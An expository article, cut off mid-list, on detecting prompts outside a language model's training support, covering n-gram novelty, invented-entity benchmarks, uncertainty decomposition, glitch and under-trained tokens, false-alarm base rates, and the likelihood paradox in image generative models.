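# Detecting when a prompt falls outside a language model's training support

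## What it means for a prompt to lie outside the training data

A language model is a program that predicts text, trained on a very large collection of documents called the pretraining data. When a user gives it a piece of text, the prompt, it produces a continuation. It does so even when the pretraining data has almost no bearing on the prompt, and the continuation usually reads as smoothly as any other. Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of machine learning that tries to flag such inputs before anyone relies on the output. An early difficulty for language models is that people mean several different things by "outside the training data", and a method that detects one of them can miss the others completely.

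### Every string has some probability

A model handles text as tokens, chunks that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given the tokens so far, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each number and divides by the sum. The probability of a whole string is then a product, one factor per token:

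p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

A softmax never gives a token probability zero, because *e* to any power is greater than zero. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and the probability that the text ends there, so it is never zero either. A distribution's support is the set of outcomes to which it gives non-zero probability. The support of a softmax model is therefore every string of tokens, so it can't show where the training data were.

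*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a way to split text into tokens that cannot occur in training data. The program that splits text into tokens always splits a given text the same way. For GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, it turns "the" into a single token. The tokens "t" and "he" would spell the same word, but the program never splits it that way, so the pair cannot stand for "the" in any training corpus, however large. GPT-2 still gives the pair some probability.

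A different region matters for prediction. This region, which we can call training support, consists of the possible texts that the training data cover well enough to constrain the model's predictions. It has no sharp boundary, and we can't determine it from the model's softmax output.

### Why looking the prompt up does not help

The obvious alternative is to search the training data for the prompt, which can be done quickly when the data are public. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that takes seconds to find word-for-word matches between a model's output and its full training data of several trillion tokens. Many developers keep their training data private, but a bigger problem is that almost no prompt of substantial length will have an exact match, so the search barely distinguishes one prompt from another.

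Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, measured this on the Pile, a public corpus of 334 billion tokens. They took 500 documents that people had written after the Pile's cutoff date, Reddit posts and scientific texts, and checked which runs of tokens already occurred in it. Only 5% of the two-token runs were new. Of the ten-token runs, 98% were new, and of the hundred-token runs, all of them. The longest match anywhere was 66 tokens. Nothing about these documents was exotic: by the researchers' account, both kinds of text fall within the Pile's own distribution. (The Pile's own held-out portion gave far more matches, a quarter of its documents sharing a run of 50 tokens with the training portion, which Merrill and colleagues put down to duplicated material.)

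A paragraph-long prompt almost certainly does not appear verbatim in the training data, although a single common word almost always does. A model that could handle only text from its corpus would fail on nearly everything that people type. Verbatim occurrence therefore does not explain why a model handles some prompts well and others badly.

### Three questions

Someone who worries that a prompt lies outside the training data may be asking any of these:

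1. Is the prompt unlike the pretraining data?
2. Is it unlike some chosen reference set, that is, the examples that a detector treats as normal?
3. Do the training data leave its continuation underdetermined, so that models which fit those data equally well could continue it differently?

Similarity to the pretraining data is the most natural criterion, but also the hardest to test. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, attributes the scarcity of detection research on large language models mainly to their immense training corpora, which make it difficult to tell what a model has not seen. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) likewise calls the boundary "blurry". Researchers who want a clear case have to construct one. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small character-level model from scratch on simple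 stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and then added typos to the test stories. Typos were new to that model, but they would not be new to a model trained on text from across the web.

Most published detectors instead compare a prompt with a reference set, because a reference set is practical to collect. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, states explicitly that out-of-distribution means different from the deployment reference, "not absent from the model's pretraining data". The detector learns what is normal from 200 to 250 examples. In one task, non-toxic conversations are normal and toxic ones are anomalous, though any large scrape of the web will contain plenty of both. In *AP-OOD*, by Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), the reference is the data on which a summarizer or a translator learned its task. A cooking recipe is then out-of-distribution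 for a news summarizer, even if its pretraining data included many recipes. In this usage, out-of-distribution means from a different source than the reference set, so the term means very little unless the reference is named. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the common detectors built on classifiers measure something other than this difference in source.

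The idea of an underdetermined prediction comes from a different line of work. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, note that extrapolation can mean predicting on inputs outside the support of the training data, predicting with high statistical uncertainty, or predicting in a way that depends on arbitrary choices such as a random seed. Their method, local ensembles, is designed to detect the last of these. They call a prediction underdetermined when many different predictions are equally consistent with the training data, the model's architecture and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). For example, two models might score the same on every training document but give different dates for the same battle. The date would then depend on arbitrary choices in training, even if the prompt looked ordinary.

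### Improbable prompts and uncertain continuations

The distinction that causes the most confusion in practice is between the probability of the prompt and the certainty of what follows it. The usual measure of the former is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_t₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Text with lower perplexity is easier to predict.

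A prompt can be very unlike ordinary writing and still have a next token that is easy to predict. If someone draws 128 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance of getting that particular string is below one in 10⁶⁰¹, and on average no predictor can achieve a perplexity below 50,000 on such a string. It is hard to think of a prompt further from ordinary writing. But if the prompt then repeats the string and stops partway through, anyone can find the next token by looking back at the first copy.

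Language models can continue some sequences that never appeared in training by copying from earlier in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. They do this even in repeated sequences of completely random tokens, which are still a standard test for such heads. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) uses 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once, and notes that no part of the copying circuit depends on what the tokens mean. Presumably this works because ordinary documents often repeat themselves, so a model can learn the copying rule without ever seeing the particular string to be copied. A detector based on the prompt's perplexity would flag these prompts even though the continuation is hardly in doubt.

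In the opposite case, the prompt looks much more ordinary. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 names for things that do not exist, such as the "Dock Hill miners' strike" and the "Battle for Wagner", by recombining pieces of real names. They removed every candidate that appeared in Dolma, a public corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens, and human raters found the remaining names about as plausible as rare real ones. (Absence from a corpus doesn't prove non-existence, and in a later check a web search flagged 4.6% of the names as real.) A question about when the Dock Hill miners' strike began is good English, and there is no reason for its perplexity to stand out, but there is no correct date to give. From real strikes in the training data, a model can learn that the answer should be a year and perhaps a month, but not which date to give.

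Models often make up an answer when their training data doesn't contain one. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, Google's Gemma 3 12B put it in North Tarrytown, New York. On a subset of invented events, places and works, the same model answered 85% of the questions about place and 77% of those about date. The newer Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 28% and 14%.

Gemini mostly declined, which complicates the example a little. A reply that no such strike is on record is also a continuation. Developers can train a model to give that reply reliably, which makes it well determined even though the date is not. The wording of the question also matters. Across the full benchmark, the six models that Jung and Gonen tested treated the invention as real in 33.4% of the questions about what a name meant, and in 16.2% of those that asked directly whether the thing existed. Whether a continuation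 is determined therefore depends on the prompt's wording and on all of the model's training, including both the original documents and later fine-tuning.

### Uncertainty in the text and uncertainty from ignorance

A continuation can be determined even when no single token is certain. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses the example of a fair coin, where no amount of extra data or context would improve on a prediction of 50% heads. Uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor is called aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Another survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), gives the example of a model trained mostly on English that has to handle a language with little existing text. More text in that language would help the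 model.

For next-token prediction the distinction has an exact form. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, start from the model's average loss, the negative log-probability that it gives to the token that really comes next, and split it in two:

L(q) = E[ H(p) ] + E[ KL(p ‖ q) ]

Here p is the true distribution of the next token in a given context, q is the model's prediction, and E averages over contexts. H(p) is the entropy of p, the randomness that no model can remove. KL(p ‖ q) measures how far q is from p and is zero only when the two are equal. For a fair coin, a model that predicts 50% heads has a loss of 0.69, all of it irreducible. A model that predicts 90% heads has a loss of 1.20, of which 0.51 is reducible. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues identify the irreducible part with aleatoric uncertainty and, for a calibrated model,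 the reducible part with epistemic uncertainty. A model is calibrated if tokens to which it gives 70% probability occur 70% of the time.

We can observe q but not p. A 50/50 prediction looks the same whether the model has learned all there is to learn about a coin or hasn't learned which of two names is right. Calibration doesn't distinguish these cases either. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a predictor that ignores the context and always returns each token's overall frequency is perfectly calibrated. The main reason to compare several models is that one model's predictions can't separate the two cases. If several models fit the same data equally well and still disagree, the disagreement cannot come from the text. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models can make the same mistake.

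This matters most to people who use a predictor by describing situations that no document has described. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats prompting as a way to sample from a counterfactual world in which the words of the prompt really did enter the training set. A user might describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the outcome one year later. The user needs a prediction because no report of the outcome exists, but that also makes the answer hard to trust. Such a prompt can be fluent even when the training data contain almost no information about how the project turns out, so a warning that flagged only strange wording would not help this user. The paper argues more generally that someone who knows only that a model learned to predict can do nothing safely with it, since its behavior off-distribution could be arbitrary.

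### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A detector assigns each prompt a single number, the detection score. An operator then picks a threshold and treats every prompt beyond it as unusual. According to Hofmann and colleagues, operators typically set the threshold so that 95% of normal examples from a separate validation set pass, which leaves a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Papers differ on the direction of the score. Hofmann and colleagues use low scores for unusual text, while Saghir uses higher scores for more anomalous inputs.

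To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The AUROC is the chance that a random out-of-distribution example scores as more anomalous than a random normal one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two out-of-distribution prompts score 7 and 3 and three normal ones score 1, 4 and 5, the out-of-distribution prompt has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score normal prompts as more anomalous than out-of-distribution ones.

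A high AUROC still doesn't tell an operator how many alarms will be right. Take a detector that catches 95% of unusual prompts and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. (If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.99, which would look superb in a paper.) Let one prompt in a thousand be unusual, and run a million prompts through it:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
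| Unusual prompts | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary prompts | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| All prompts | 50,900 | 949,100 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 50,900 alarms, 950 are right, a little under 2%. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), on the detection of AI-generated images, gives the general formula. With π for the share of unusual cases, TPR for the hit rate and FPR for the false-alarm rate,

precision = π · TPR / ( π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR )

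Ignoring π is the base-rate fallacy. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) stresses that precision depends on how common the unusual cases are in a way that summaries such as the AUROC do not. For example, *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models as citation checkers, calculates that if 2% of citations are bad, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms.

Lowering the false-alarm rate improves precision far more than raising the hit rate. Catching all 1,000 unusual prompts in the example instead of 950 would leave precision at about 2%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag only about one ordinary prompt in a thousand, instead of one in twenty.

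## Vocabulary tokens that never appeared in training

A single token's absence from the training data tells us more than a paragraph's, because nearly every paragraph a user types is absent. A vocabulary is a fixed list, typically of 30,000 to 260,000 tokens, and anyone who has the training corpus can count how often each one occurs. A few never or almost never occur, and models behave oddly when a prompt contains one. Researchers call these glitch tokens or under-trained tokens. The counts are available for some models, so we can check a detector's results against the training data, which is rarely possible for whole prompts.

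### SolidGoldMagikarp

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) made glitch tokens widely known in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They were clustering the token embeddings of OpenAI's GPT models, where an embedding is the row of numbers a model looks up for a token. The same few strings kept appearing near the centers of the clusters, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat these strings, it returned "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for " TheNitromeFan". An older GPT-3 model responded to similar requests with evasions, insults and, in one case, "You are a banana."

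Rumbelow and Watkins then asked first GPT-3 and then ChatGPT to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. They found 374 problem tokens and judged about 133 of them "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused ones were mostly word fragments that seldom stand alone, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT returned as "physics".

Readers of the post traced several of the names to regular users of r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards by ones. Some of these users have posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments containing just a number. The likely explanation is that the names were common in the text used to build the vocabulary, and OpenAI then left most of that text out of the model's training data.

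One reader also noticed that ChatGPT sometimes replaced such a token with text that fit the context. When asked to repeat "There once was a Mechdragon from New Orleans", it wrote "a person from New Orleans". For "2+5=ertodd", it wrote "2+5=7".

### How a token ends up without training

Most developers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts from single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. A string gets its own token just by being frequent in the sample. The developers then train the model, often on a different or more heavily filtered corpus. If the filter removes a forum, the usernames of its most active members can still have tokens that never appear in training.

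A token can also go unused when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same corpus. Byte-pair encoding builds long tokens out of shorter ones, and the shorter ones stay in the vocabulary. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "rastructure", a token in Alibaba's Qwen3.8 that is an intermediate step in building "Infrastructure". When the longer word occurs in a text, the tokenizer completes the merge, so the model never receives the fragment by itself. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) cites an estimate that about 10% of the tokens in major vocabularies are leftovers of this kind, which were frequent while the vocabulary was being built but are rare in the tokenizer's final output.

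### What training does to an unused row

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) introduces a detector that examines a model's weights to look for unused tokens. It relies on two tables, each with one row per token. The input table holds the embeddings that the model looks up when it reads a prompt. The model uses the output table to predict the next token. It processes the text so far into a vector h, takes the dot product of h with each token's output row u_t, and passes the results, u_t · h, to the softmax.

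If a token never occurs in the training text, the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight, is zero for its input row at every step. Without weight decay, the row keeps its random starting value, which is usually small. Many developers use weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly less than one at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, for example, that number is 0.99997, and the row shrinks to about 5% of its original length after 100,000 steps. A short input row is therefore the first indicator that a token may never have appeared in training.

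Output rows behave differently, because the softmax involves every token at every position. If L is the loss at one position and p_t is the probability that the model gives to token t, the gradient for that token's output row is

∂L/∂u_t = (p_t − y_t) · h

where y_t is 1 if t is the token that really comes next and 0 if it isn't. For a token that never occurs, y_t is always 0. Each training step then subtracts a small multiple of h from the row, which makes the token less likely in that context, and no step ever pulls the row back. All unused tokens receive much the same pushes, so their rows drift in a shared direction.

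The second indicator measures how closely a token's output row matches that direction. It requires a set R of tokens that are certain to be unused. Averaging their output rows gives a reference vector, and the indicator is the cosine distance of each token's row from it:

u_ref = (1/|R|) · Σ u_i, summed over the tokens i in R

d(t) = 1 − (u_t · u_ref) / (‖u_t‖ ‖u_ref‖)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. A small distance is suspicious. (This is the reverse of the usual arrangement, in which the reference set consists of normal examples.)

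Suitable reference tokens are easy to find because many vocabularies include placeholders. GPT-J, an open model that uses the GPT-2 vocabulary, has 143 of them, which pad the vocabulary to 50,400 tokens. *MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) instead added dummy tokens that never occurred in the training data and used them to compare two vocabularies in small models. The vocabularies shared their first 90%, but one filled the rest with more word pieces and the other with common phrases such as "in the morning". The vocabulary with phrases had far fewer tokens close to the dummies, presumably because the word pieces left to add at that stage are rarer than the phrases.

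Some models, including GPT-2, use one table for both input and output. Training on outputs still updates an unused token's row, so the row's length is a less reliable sign that the token never appeared in the input. This may explain why Rumbelow and Watkins found the strange tokens unusually close to the average of all embeddings in GPT-J, which has separate tables, while in the largest GPT-2 model they tend to be among the farthest from it. A detector based on distance from the average would have needed to flag small distances in one model and large distances in the other, even though both have the same vocabulary.

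The last step is to ask the model to repeat the suspect token. This is a fair test because language models can copy even random sequences of familiar tokens. To copy a token, the model has to recognize its input row and then give a high score to its output row, and it has not been trained to do either for an unused token. Land and Bartolo use several prompts in which repetition is the obvious continuation, and they count a token as under-trained only if the model gives it near-zero probability on every prompt.

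### Checking the detector against token counts

OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, comes with its training data, so Land and Bartolo could compare their indicators with the number of times each token really occurred. Tokens with few or no occurrences stood out on the indicators, as the argument about gradients predicts. (Corpus counts can also serve to test perplexity, but there the object is whole passages.)

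They also ran the repetition test on nearly the whole vocabulary (49,575 tokens), including tokens the indicator had ranked as normal. Of the 191 tokens that failed, 175 were among the 993 the indicator ranked as most suspect, so the top 2% of the ranking contained 92% of the failures. Among the other 48,582 tokens, 16 failed, or about one in 3,000.

Most of the 993 suspects passed the repetition test because 2% of the vocabulary was examined and there were only 191 failures to find. Even a perfect ranking would have had a precision of 19%, and this one had 18%. Some of the suspects that passed may also be rare tokens that appeared in training just often enough for the model to copy them.

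The results for OLMo are typical. Across the model families that Land and Bartolo examined, under-trained tokens made up around 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary, or about 50 to 500 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000.

### GPT-oss and GPT-5

GPT-5's weights are private, but in 2025 OpenAI released GPT-oss, an open model with the same vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. Researchers can therefore pick out suspicious tokens from the GPT-oss embeddings and try them on GPT-5.

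As expected, some of GPT-oss's input rows are very short. About 936 have a length of around 2, while the longest reach almost 250. The short rows belong mainly to reserved placeholders and single bytes, including the eleven bytes from F5 to FF, which cannot occur in correctly encoded training text because UTF-8, the standard text encoding, never uses them.

However, many tokens that GPT-5 has trouble with have long rows. Apart from ordinary English words, the longest rows include Abkhaz words and the names and slogans of Chinese gambling and adult websites. When someone asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it returned a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The meaning is roughly right but the language is wrong, which suggests that the token appeared in training, but too rarely for the model to learn to reproduce it.

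A further test had each model translate 49 Chinese tokens with especially long input rows and name their language, four times per token. GPT-5 was right all four times for 18 of the tokens and wrong all four times for 19. Anthropic's Claude 4 was right every time, presumably because its tokenizer splits the same text into different pieces. It is unclear why such tokens have long input rows, since unused rows should shrink and a few appearances in training would not obviously make a row longer than those of common words. A detector that flagged only short input rows would have missed all 49 tokens.

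The output table of GPT-oss gives a better signal for tokens of this kind. Miyashita scores each token from the output table alone, with no reference set and without running the model. The method is singular value decomposition, which factors the output table W, with one row per token, into W = U S Vᵀ. In effect, this rotates the coordinate axes so that the first captures as much of the variation in the table as possible, the second as much as possible of the remainder, and so on. The score of token v adds up the sizes of its coordinates on the new axes:

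WPS(v) = Σ S_k · |U_vk|, summed over the axes k

The Weighted Projection Score (WPS) amounts to another measure of the row's length, using absolute values instead of squares. In the larger GPT-oss model, which has 120 billion parameters, the average score is 9.95. Reserved entries at the end of the vocabulary have the lowest scores, around 0.63, followed by a dense group of Chinese lottery and gambling phrases at around 0.87. Such phrases therefore have some of the longest rows in the input table and some of the shortest in the output table.

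Miyashita treats every token whose score is more than two standard deviations below the average as a candidate. This gives 9,819 candidates in GPT-oss (4.9% of the vocabulary), 5,885 in Qwen2.5-1.5B (3.9%) and 5,543 in Gemma-2-2B (2.2%). These counts don't measure how many tokens are under-trained, because if the scores followed a bell curve, the same cut-off would pick out 2.3% of any vocabulary, even one in which every token was well trained. In Gemma, the lowest-scoring entries are mostly single characters, control characters and duplicates, which Miyashita considers redundant entries rather than glitch tokens in the usual sense. The score's precision is unknown because Miyashita has not yet tested it against labeled glitch tokens.

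### When a model fails on a token that it knows under another spelling

Counts based on behavior alone are much higher. Tang and colleagues asked ten models to repeat each token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. They classed a token as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks, and by that definition 12% to 20% of each vocabulary were glitches. Counting only failures on the repetition task gives 7% to 10%, still many times Land and Bartolo's figure.

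Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers score repetition. Tang and colleagues require the model's first-choice answer to match the token exactly, so a model that answers "physics" when given "ysics" fails. Land and Bartolo count a failure only when the model gives the token almost no probability. Model size also matters, since the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 failed to repeat 11,733 tokens, while the 70-billion-parameter version, which has the same vocabulary, failed to repeat 10,049. Failure to repeat a token therefore does not by itself show that the token was missing from the training data.

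Tang and colleagues also show that the fault is narrow, since they can usually repair it without changing the model. They replace each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text. This fixes 85% of glitch tokens on average, or 82% if the only criterion for a glitch token is that the model fails to repeat it. It also lowers the average loss on the same 32 tokens of following text by 3.8%.

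One example is "fortawesome", the name behind a library of web icons. A model that received it as a single token described a game about building forts. When the user typed "fort awesome", with a space, the model described the icon library. The training data contained information about the library, but the model couldn't retrieve it from the single token. Flagging "fortawesome" would therefore be correct for the token, but it wouldn't show that the model had learned nothing about the subject.

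### A new combination has no row

All of these weight-based indicators depend on each token having its own rows in the model's tables, which can show signs of a lack of training. The model stores no separate weights for combinations of tokens, such as the 2.5 billion ordered pairs that a vocabulary of 50,000 allows, so there is nothing to inspect for a pair that never occurred in training.

Most of the prompts that worry people are new combinations of familiar tokens. The invented "Dock Hill miners' strike" is made of common words, each with well-trained rows, and no check of the vocabulary could reveal that the strike never happened. (Whether the model's activations, the values that it computes while reading, differ for unfamiliar names is a separate question.)

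Familiar words can also trigger behavior that looks like a glitch. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, Hruss (2026) found that the phrase "see the below", followed by a dash on a new line, drew strange responses from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which seemed at first to be showing other users' prompts. Hruss came to think the model was completing what looked like an unfinished prompt. A test in *Claude Opus 5 Dangling Document Effect* (2026) supports that explanation. The input was the start of a file header that broke off after the word "post", and the replies began with "_id:", "_title:" or "_categories:", which complete it as "post_id", "post_title" and "post_categories". A constant error in the chat software would not have produced replies that fit the user's last word so closely.

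Tang and colleagues cite Hruss's discovery as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models. But the prompt contains only some of the most common words in English, so there is no reason to think the embedding rows for "see", "the" or "below" are untrained.

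## Image models that rate unfamiliar pictures as more likely than familiar ones

A model's tables have no row for a new combination of familiar tokens, but the model does compute a probability for it, which is the obvious thing to check next. In 1994, the computer scientist Christopher Bishop proposed a similar check for neural networks. He suggested fitting a second model to estimate how densely the training inputs cover each region, and refusing to make predictions where the density is low. For years, density models were too poor for this to work on data as complex as images. By 2018 they were good enough to try, and the results led researchers to start distrusting likelihood as a way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

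### The 2018 experiment

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the proposal in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained image models only on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs of animals and vehicles, then scored held-out CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures from SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View. The reference set and the training data were therefore the same, which is rarely true for detectors that work on language models.

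The experiments covered three kinds of model. Glow is a normalizing flow, which turns an image into random noise through reversible steps, and this lets it compute an exact density. A density is the continuous counterpart of a probability, and multiplying it by the volume of a small region gives the chance of landing there. PixelCNN predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts tokens. A variational autoencoder compresses each image to a short code and reconstructs it, and its likelihood is approximate.

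The usual score for such models is the number of bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −(1/D) · log₂ p(x)

Here D is the number of color values in the image, which is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Two raised to this score is roughly the perplexity per color value, so lower scores mean more likely images. Glow gave these averages:

| Trained on | Scored on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
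| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test images | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST, test images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.262 |

The model trained on photographs assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to photographs. The gap was 1.075 bits per value, or about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 values, so a typical house number has a density some 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph. A few outliers do not explain the gap, since the whole distribution of scores is shifted toward higher likelihood for house numbers. PixelCNN and the autoencoder showed the same pattern. In a later replication with Glow, the AUROC was 0.083, which means the house number was scored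 as more normal than the photograph in more than nine pairs out of ten.

The effect disappears when the datasets are swapped. A Glow model trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, as Bishop's proposal requires. *Resultant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that likelihood alone separates the two datasets in this direction with an AUROC of nearly 1, and that several detectors designed to fix the original failure do worse here.

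Nalisnick and colleagues tried several ways to remove the effect. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because images of house numbers scored higher at every stage of training. The effect also remained in a version of Glow whose reversible steps stretch or squeeze space by the same amount for every image, although variation in that amount had at first seemed to be the cause.

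"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" attributes the result to variance. The house numbers in SVHN have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, nearer to the center of the distribution. An approximation for the equal-stretch version of Glow predicts that the dataset with less variance will then have the higher likelihood, whatever the model's weights. Shifting the pixel values of both datasets toward mid-gray also raised the likelihood of both. In the extreme case, images of a single flat color scored 0.589, better than any real pictures.

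This effect can occur without a neural network. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 pixels and got an AUROC of 0.02 on house numbers. The effect has also persisted since the 2018 models. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, reproduced it with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still lists this likelihood paradox as a limit on the reliability of likelihood scores.

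### Entropy plus divergence

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the failure with the same identity that splits a language model's loss into an irreducible and a reducible part. This time the data come from a test source Q, which need not be the training source:

E[ −log p(x) ] = H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ p), averaging over x from Q

A detector needs the divergence KL(Q ‖ p), but the likelihood gives only its sum with the test source's entropy, H(Q). If P is the training source, the unfamiliar source looks more likely on average whenever

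H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ p) < H(P) + KL(P ‖ p)

Images from a simple source can therefore get a higher average likelihood than the training data, despite a large divergence from the model, if the source's entropy is low enough. This can happen even with a perfect model, for which KL(P ‖ p) is zero.

In the table, the Glow model trained on house numbers needs 2.057 bits per dimension to encode them, so their entropy can't be higher than that. The model trained on photographs needs 2.389 for the same images. Its divergence from the house-number source is therefore at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. That is a very large mismatch, but it doesn't show in the total because photographs need so many more bits to begin with.

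The identity also explains why the effect runs only one way. No model's average negative log-likelihood on a source can be lower than the source's entropy. If CIFAR-10's entropy is above 2.057 bits per dimension, as the variety of its pictures suggests, then a model trained on house numbers must assign CIFAR-10 pictures a lower likelihood on average than house numbers, however it behaves outside its training data.

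These results describe averages, but a detector has to judge single images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem partly address this with Chebyshev's inequality. For pairs with one image from each source, μ is the average amount by which the unfamiliar image's log-likelihood exceeds the familiar one's, and σ² is the variance of that difference. If μ is positive, the unfamiliar image scores higher with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². When the entropy gap is large and the scores vary little, likelihood ranks nearly every pair wrongly.

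### A coin with 90% heads

A biased coin shows the same effect without any approximation. Suppose a model perfectly describes a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and each input is a run of 100 tosses. A head takes log₂(1/0.9) = 0.152 bits to encode, and a tail takes log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits. A run of 100 heads takes 15.2 bits, while a typical run of 90 heads and 10 tails takes 46.9.

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 100 flips is all heads. It is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 90 heads, but it still occurs only once in about 38,000 attempts. Sequences with exactly 90 heads occur 13% of the time because there are about 17 trillion of them. Anyone who saw 100 straight heads would have good reason to suspect a different coin, but a detector that flags low probability would rank that sequence as the most normal.

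In terms of the identity, four sources compare like this, in bits per run of 100 tosses:

| Source of the run | Entropy | Divergence from the model | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 90% coin itself | 46.9 | 0 | 46.9 |
| A two-headed coin | 0 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| A fair coin | 100 | 73.7 | 173.7 |
| A machine that always gives 90 heads, then 10 tails | 0 | 46.9 | 46.9 |

Likelihood catches the fair coin, which is noisier than the training source. It misses the two-headed coin, which is simpler.

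The chance that a model produces something that looks like the other source is roughly 2^−D, where D is the divergence in bits. For the two-headed coin, this is 2^−15.2, or about one in 38,000. For house numbers, the divergence is at least 1,020 bits, so the chance is at most about 2^−1020. This is why the model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates a house number even though it gives each one a high likelihood.

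Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the role of entropy by increasing it. The method compares each image with a stored bank of familiar ones and adds more random disturbance the less similar the image is. This restores the expected order, with familiar images rated more likely than unfamiliar ones. The order remains correct even if the flow receives only noise instead of the image, so detection must depend on the comparison with the stored images rather than on the image's likelihood.

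### Typical sets and the typicality test

If the most probable outcome almost never occurs, a detector could look for outcomes that are too probable as well as for those that are too improbable. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built a test on this idea. A distribution's typical set consists of the sequences whose average negative log-probability is close to the entropy:

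| −(1/N) · log p(x₁, …, x_N) − H(p) | ≤ ε

When sequences are long, nearly every sequence the distribution produces is in the typical set, although the most probable one may not be. The standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is a common example. Its density is highest at the center, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about √3,072 ≈ 55 units away. If the center is a uniform gray image, the distribution practically never produces anything like it.

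The typicality test works on a batch of M images from the same source:

1. Average the negative log-likelihood over the training set, as an estimate of the entropy.
2. Draw many batches of M images from a validation set and record how far each batch's average lies from that estimate, in either direction.
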